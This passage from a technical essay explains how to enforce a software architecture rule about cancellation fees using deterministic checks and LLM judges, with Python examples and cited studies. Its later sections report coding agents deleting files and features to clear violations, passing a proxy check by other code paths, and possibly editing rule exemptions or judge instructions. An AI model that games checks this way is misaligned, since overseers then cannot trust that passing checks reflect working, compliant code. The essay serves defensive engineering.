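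For 100 of the specifications, Zhong and colleagues repeated the test but showed the agents the code that broke the specification. The share of fully correct checks fell by 19 to 31 points, because agents modelled their checks on the faulty code. Some checks accepted that code and rejected the correct version. If a team's code already breaks its rule, as in the Go project with 107 forbidden imports, an agent that reads the code first may write a check that the code passes. Before relying on a new check, the team should run it on an example that should fail and several different ones that should pass.

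### Language models as judges

A team can also skip the translation and have a model compare the code with the sentence. Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*, tried this with architecture decision records, short documents in which a team notes a design choice, its context and its consequences. They extracted 1,317 decisions from 980 records in 109 open-source projects.

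For each decision, a search program picked the five most similar pieces of code. Marco-o1, a small open-weight model, then classified the code as compliant, non-compliant, or not enough on its own to settle the question. Three other small models reviewed the classification. The researchers checked 305 of the decisions by hand.

Marco-o1 judged 91.1 per cent of the 305 decisions correctly. The published rates imply that it found 57 of the 65 decisions that the code did not follow, and wrongly reported a violation for four of the other 240. It had most trouble recognising when the code could not show whether a decision had been followed, and identified 42 of those 61 cases.

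This accuracy applies to the five excerpts, not to the whole system. Su and colleagues told the models to answer "not compliant" if the excerpts showed no trace of the decision, even though the team might have carried it out elsewhere.

At least one model made a mistake on 92 of the 305 decisions. Of these, 42 per cent concerned deployment (how and where the software runs), 26 per cent stated a broad principle or intention, and 17 per cent concerned how modules work together. The models did best when a decision was explicit and directly visible in the code. R3 is explicit, but a fee decision can be hard to see in the code.

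Four false reports among 240 may sound harmless. But 21 per cent of the checked decisions were broken, while only 14 of the 7,480 commits that Ghimire and Damian examined added a confirmed violation. If a judge with Marco-o1's error rates read 10,000 commits like those, about 19 would contain a violation, and the expected results would be:

violations caught ≈ 19 × 57/65 ≈ 17

false alarms ≈ 9,981 × 4/240 ≈ 166

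That is about ten false alarms for every real violation. These numbers are only illustrative, because judging a commit differs from judging a recorded decision and current models may make fewer errors. But when violations are this rare, even a small false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real violations. So it makes sense that ContextCov lets its judge warn but not block.

### Working R3 into a check

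R3 places decisions about cancellation fees only in domain. Its owners first have to say what counts as a decision. Picking the amount clearly does, and so does deciding that a client owes nothing. Showing a fee on a page does not. A more exact version of the rule would be:

> Only code in domain may determine whether a client owes a cancellation fee, or how much. Other packages may request, show, store and add up the fees that domain has determined.

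A program can't recognise a decision, so the owners need a proxy, something visible in the code that usually goes with one. They can create one by giving fees a type of their own instead of passing them around as plain numbers:

```python
# domain/fees.py
from dataclasses import dataclass

@dataclass(frozen=True)
class CancellationFee:
    euros: int

def cancellation_fee(hours_left):
    return CancellationFee(20 if hours_left < 24 else 0)
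```

The functions that charge clients and print invoices now accept only a `CancellationFee`. A type checker, a program that compares the kind of value a function expects with the kind it gets, can reject a plain number there. The deterministic rule is then that only domain may create a `CancellationFee`:

```python
# checks/r3.py
import ast
from datetime import date
from pathlib import Path

ALWAYS = {"data/fees.py"}  # rebuilds fees stored in the database
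UNTIL = {"service/groups.py": date(2027, 3, 31)}  # old group bookings

def violations(path, today):
    if path.startswith("domain/") or path in ALWAYS:
        return []
    if path in UNTIL and today <= UNTIL[path]:
        return []
    tree = ast.parse(Path(path).read_text())
    return [node.lineno for node in ast.walk(tree)
            if isinstance(node, ast.Call)
            and ast.unparse(node.func).endswith("CancellationFee")]
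```

The function returns the line numbers of any code that creates a fee where it shouldn't, with two exceptions. The data package is permanently exempt because it has to rebuild fees that it reads from the database, which involves no decision. An old file for group bookings still calculates its own fees, and the owners have given themselves until the end of March 2027 to move that code. The check will start to fail on 1 April unless someone has moved the code or an owner has extended the date. A violation baseline would also tolerate the old code, but without a deadline.

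This check would miss the agent's stray fee line in service, which calculates a plain number and never creates a `CancellationFee`. Such cases are left to an LLM judge, which reads changes outside domain that touch code about cancellations. Its instructions could be:

```
Only domain may determine whether a client owes a cancellation fee,
or how much.
Breaks the rule: code outside domain that compares the notice given
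with a limit and picks an amount.
Keeps the rule: code that shows, stores or adds up fees from domain.
Answer "breaks", "keeps" or "cannot tell", and quote the line.
```

If the answer is "breaks" or "cannot tell", a reviewer gets a warning.

### False alarms and misses in ten invented changes

The ten changes below and the judge's answers are invented. They show how the owners could count errors but don't indicate how well a real judge would do.

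| Invented change | Breaks R3? | Check reports it | Judge reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| service creates a fee of 20 euros for late cancellations | yes | yes | yes |
| service calculates a plain number to show before the client confirms | yes | no | yes |
| A query in data works out fees for a monthly report | yes | no | yes |
| service skips the charge for clients with more than ten bookings | yes | no | no |
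| web shows a fee that domain determined | no | no | no |
| service adds up a client's fees for an invoice | no | no | yes |
| A test creates a fee to try out the invoice page | no | yes | no |
| service sends a reminder 24 hours before an appointment | no | no | no |
| data rebuilds a fee stored in the database | no | no | no |
| service renames a variable in the cancellation code | no | no | no |

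The deterministic check catches one of the four violations, and the judge catches three. Each raises one false alarm. Together they catch the same three violations as the judge alone and raise two false alarms.

The owners can remove the check's false alarm by exempting test files, as Ghimire and Damian's checker does. The missed violation is harder to catch, because code that skips a charge contains no amount for the check to find. An ordinary test could catch it by cancelling late for a client with eleven bookings and comparing the charge with the fee from domain.

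The judge looks better on this list, but the check gives the same answer every time, needs almost no compute and can safely block a change. Limiting the judge to changes that touch cancellations also helps when violations are rare. In the earlier calculation, suppose only 500 of the 10,000 commits touched cancellations, including all 19 violations. At the same error rate, false alarms would drop from 166 to about eight. The real number would probably be higher, because the remaining commits would be the easiest to mistake for violations.

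The owners can keep the ten changes as a test set and rerun it whenever they switch models or reword the instructions. G-Research, a research and trading firm, tests its code reviewer in a similar way, according to its *Building a code review tool*. Each regression test has one rule, one made-up diff and the expected findings, and the wording of the model's answer doesn't affect the result. In larger tests with several rules, the tool has to find every violation of a "must" rule and 75 per cent of violations of a "should" rule. The invented judge would fail the "must" standard because it missed the skipped charge.

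### Passing the check while breaking the rule

An agent can satisfy a proxy and still break the rule behind it. In Python, `dataclasses.replace(fee, euros=10)` makes a fee with a new amount without naming the class, so the R3 check would still pass.

Agents also find cruder ways. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 defects, such as a data-layer module importing a web route, in 25 pull requests to ten open-source projects. Claude Code, run with three different models, tried to repair them either alone or with findings from a commercial checker, which gave each violation's location and the goal of the repair. A run counted as a success only if the code compiled and kept its new feature.

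| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with findings | Feature removed, alone | Feature removed, with findings | The same, without the deletion check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | 13 of 125 | 7 of 125 | 19 of 125 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | 31 of 125 | 2 of 125 | 29 of 125 |
| Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | 44 of 125 | 0 of 125 | 17 of 125 |

Agents often removed a violation by deleting the file that contained it, along with the feature the pull request was meant to add. Working alone, the largest model did this most often. The checker normally warns the agent when a file added by the pull request has disappeared, and the last column shows the results when Wynter switched that warning off.

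Wynter's company makes the checker. The comparison also mixes two benefits, because agents without the checker usually had to guess the rules, while agents with it learned which rule they had broken. The deletions are still good evidence that a ban needs a second check that the required code exists and works. For R3, that could be a test that the fee appears before the client confirms. No set of checks closes every gap, but a reviewer may at least notice that a call to `replace` on a fee is odd.

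### Judges that share the author's blind spots

A model that puts a fee decision in service because it fails to recognise the violation may also miss it when judging the change. Marco-o1 missed 8 of 65 broken decisions (12 per cent), but people had written most or all of that code. If an agent's violations are mainly ones its model fails to recognise, a judge running the same model could miss a much larger share.

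There is some evidence that models err together. In the study by Su and colleagues, the answers of Marco-o1 and Qwen3 overlapped by 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen3 had seen Marco-o1's answer before giving its own, which may have inflated the agreement, although Llama 3.1 had seen it too and agreed less often. Zhong and colleagues' agents modelled checks on faulty code, and a judge can likewise take its idea of what is right from the code it is judging.

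A team can reduce the risk by using a judge from a different developer and not showing it the author's explanation of the change. It can also add every violation people find later to the test set, to see whether the judge shares the author's blind spots. The team relies less on the judge when a deterministic check covers more of the rule.

### Rules that outlive their reasons

Checks can also preserve a design that ought to change. If the clinic joined a chain whose head office set all fees, R3 would block the code the clinic needed. ContextCov adds to this danger because it turns unclear instructions into strict checks. For example, it turns "Use pnpm" (a JavaScript package manager) into a ban on three rival tools everywhere, even if the author meant only one folder. Sharma regards such false alarms as useful because they push developers to write more exact rules. That works only if someone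 has time to rewrite the rule; otherwise, people are more likely to switch the check off.

A design can change unnoticed when no check enforces it. If R3 had a check, the clinic's developers would have to propose dropping the rule, and the owners could agree quickly.

The proxy is likely to go out of date before the rule does, because R3 doesn't require a class called `CancellationFee`. If the clinic later replaced that class with a general `Charge` type for fees, deposits and refunds, the check would find nothing and keep passing, no matter where the fees were decided. The owners should keep the original sentence and its reason next to the check, so that whoever changes the type knows what the check was for. They should also keep an example that the check must reject, so that they notice if it stops working.

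### Who may change the rule

As with ArchCI, an agent could edit the rule it is breaking. It could add its file to `ALWAYS`, move a date in `UNTIL` or soften the judge's instructions. With ContextCov, which generates its checks from the context file, an agent could reword a sentence in that file. Sharma suggests agents could propose corrections to badly worded rules, but assumes authorised maintainers write the file. The paper recommends guarding it as strictly as the files that control a project's automated builds. Wynter went further and made the rule files read-only for the agent.

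The clinic could keep the check, its exceptions, the judge's instructions and the test set in one folder, and configure its code host to require an owner's approval for any change there. The server should use these files from the main branch, not from the submitted change. An agent could then propose a weaker R3, but its code would still have to pass the current version.

Approval protects the rule only if the owner sees what is changing. Moving an exception's end date from 2027 to 2028 changes one digit, which is easy to miss in a pull request with 500 lines of new code. Changes to the rules should therefore go in separate pull requests.
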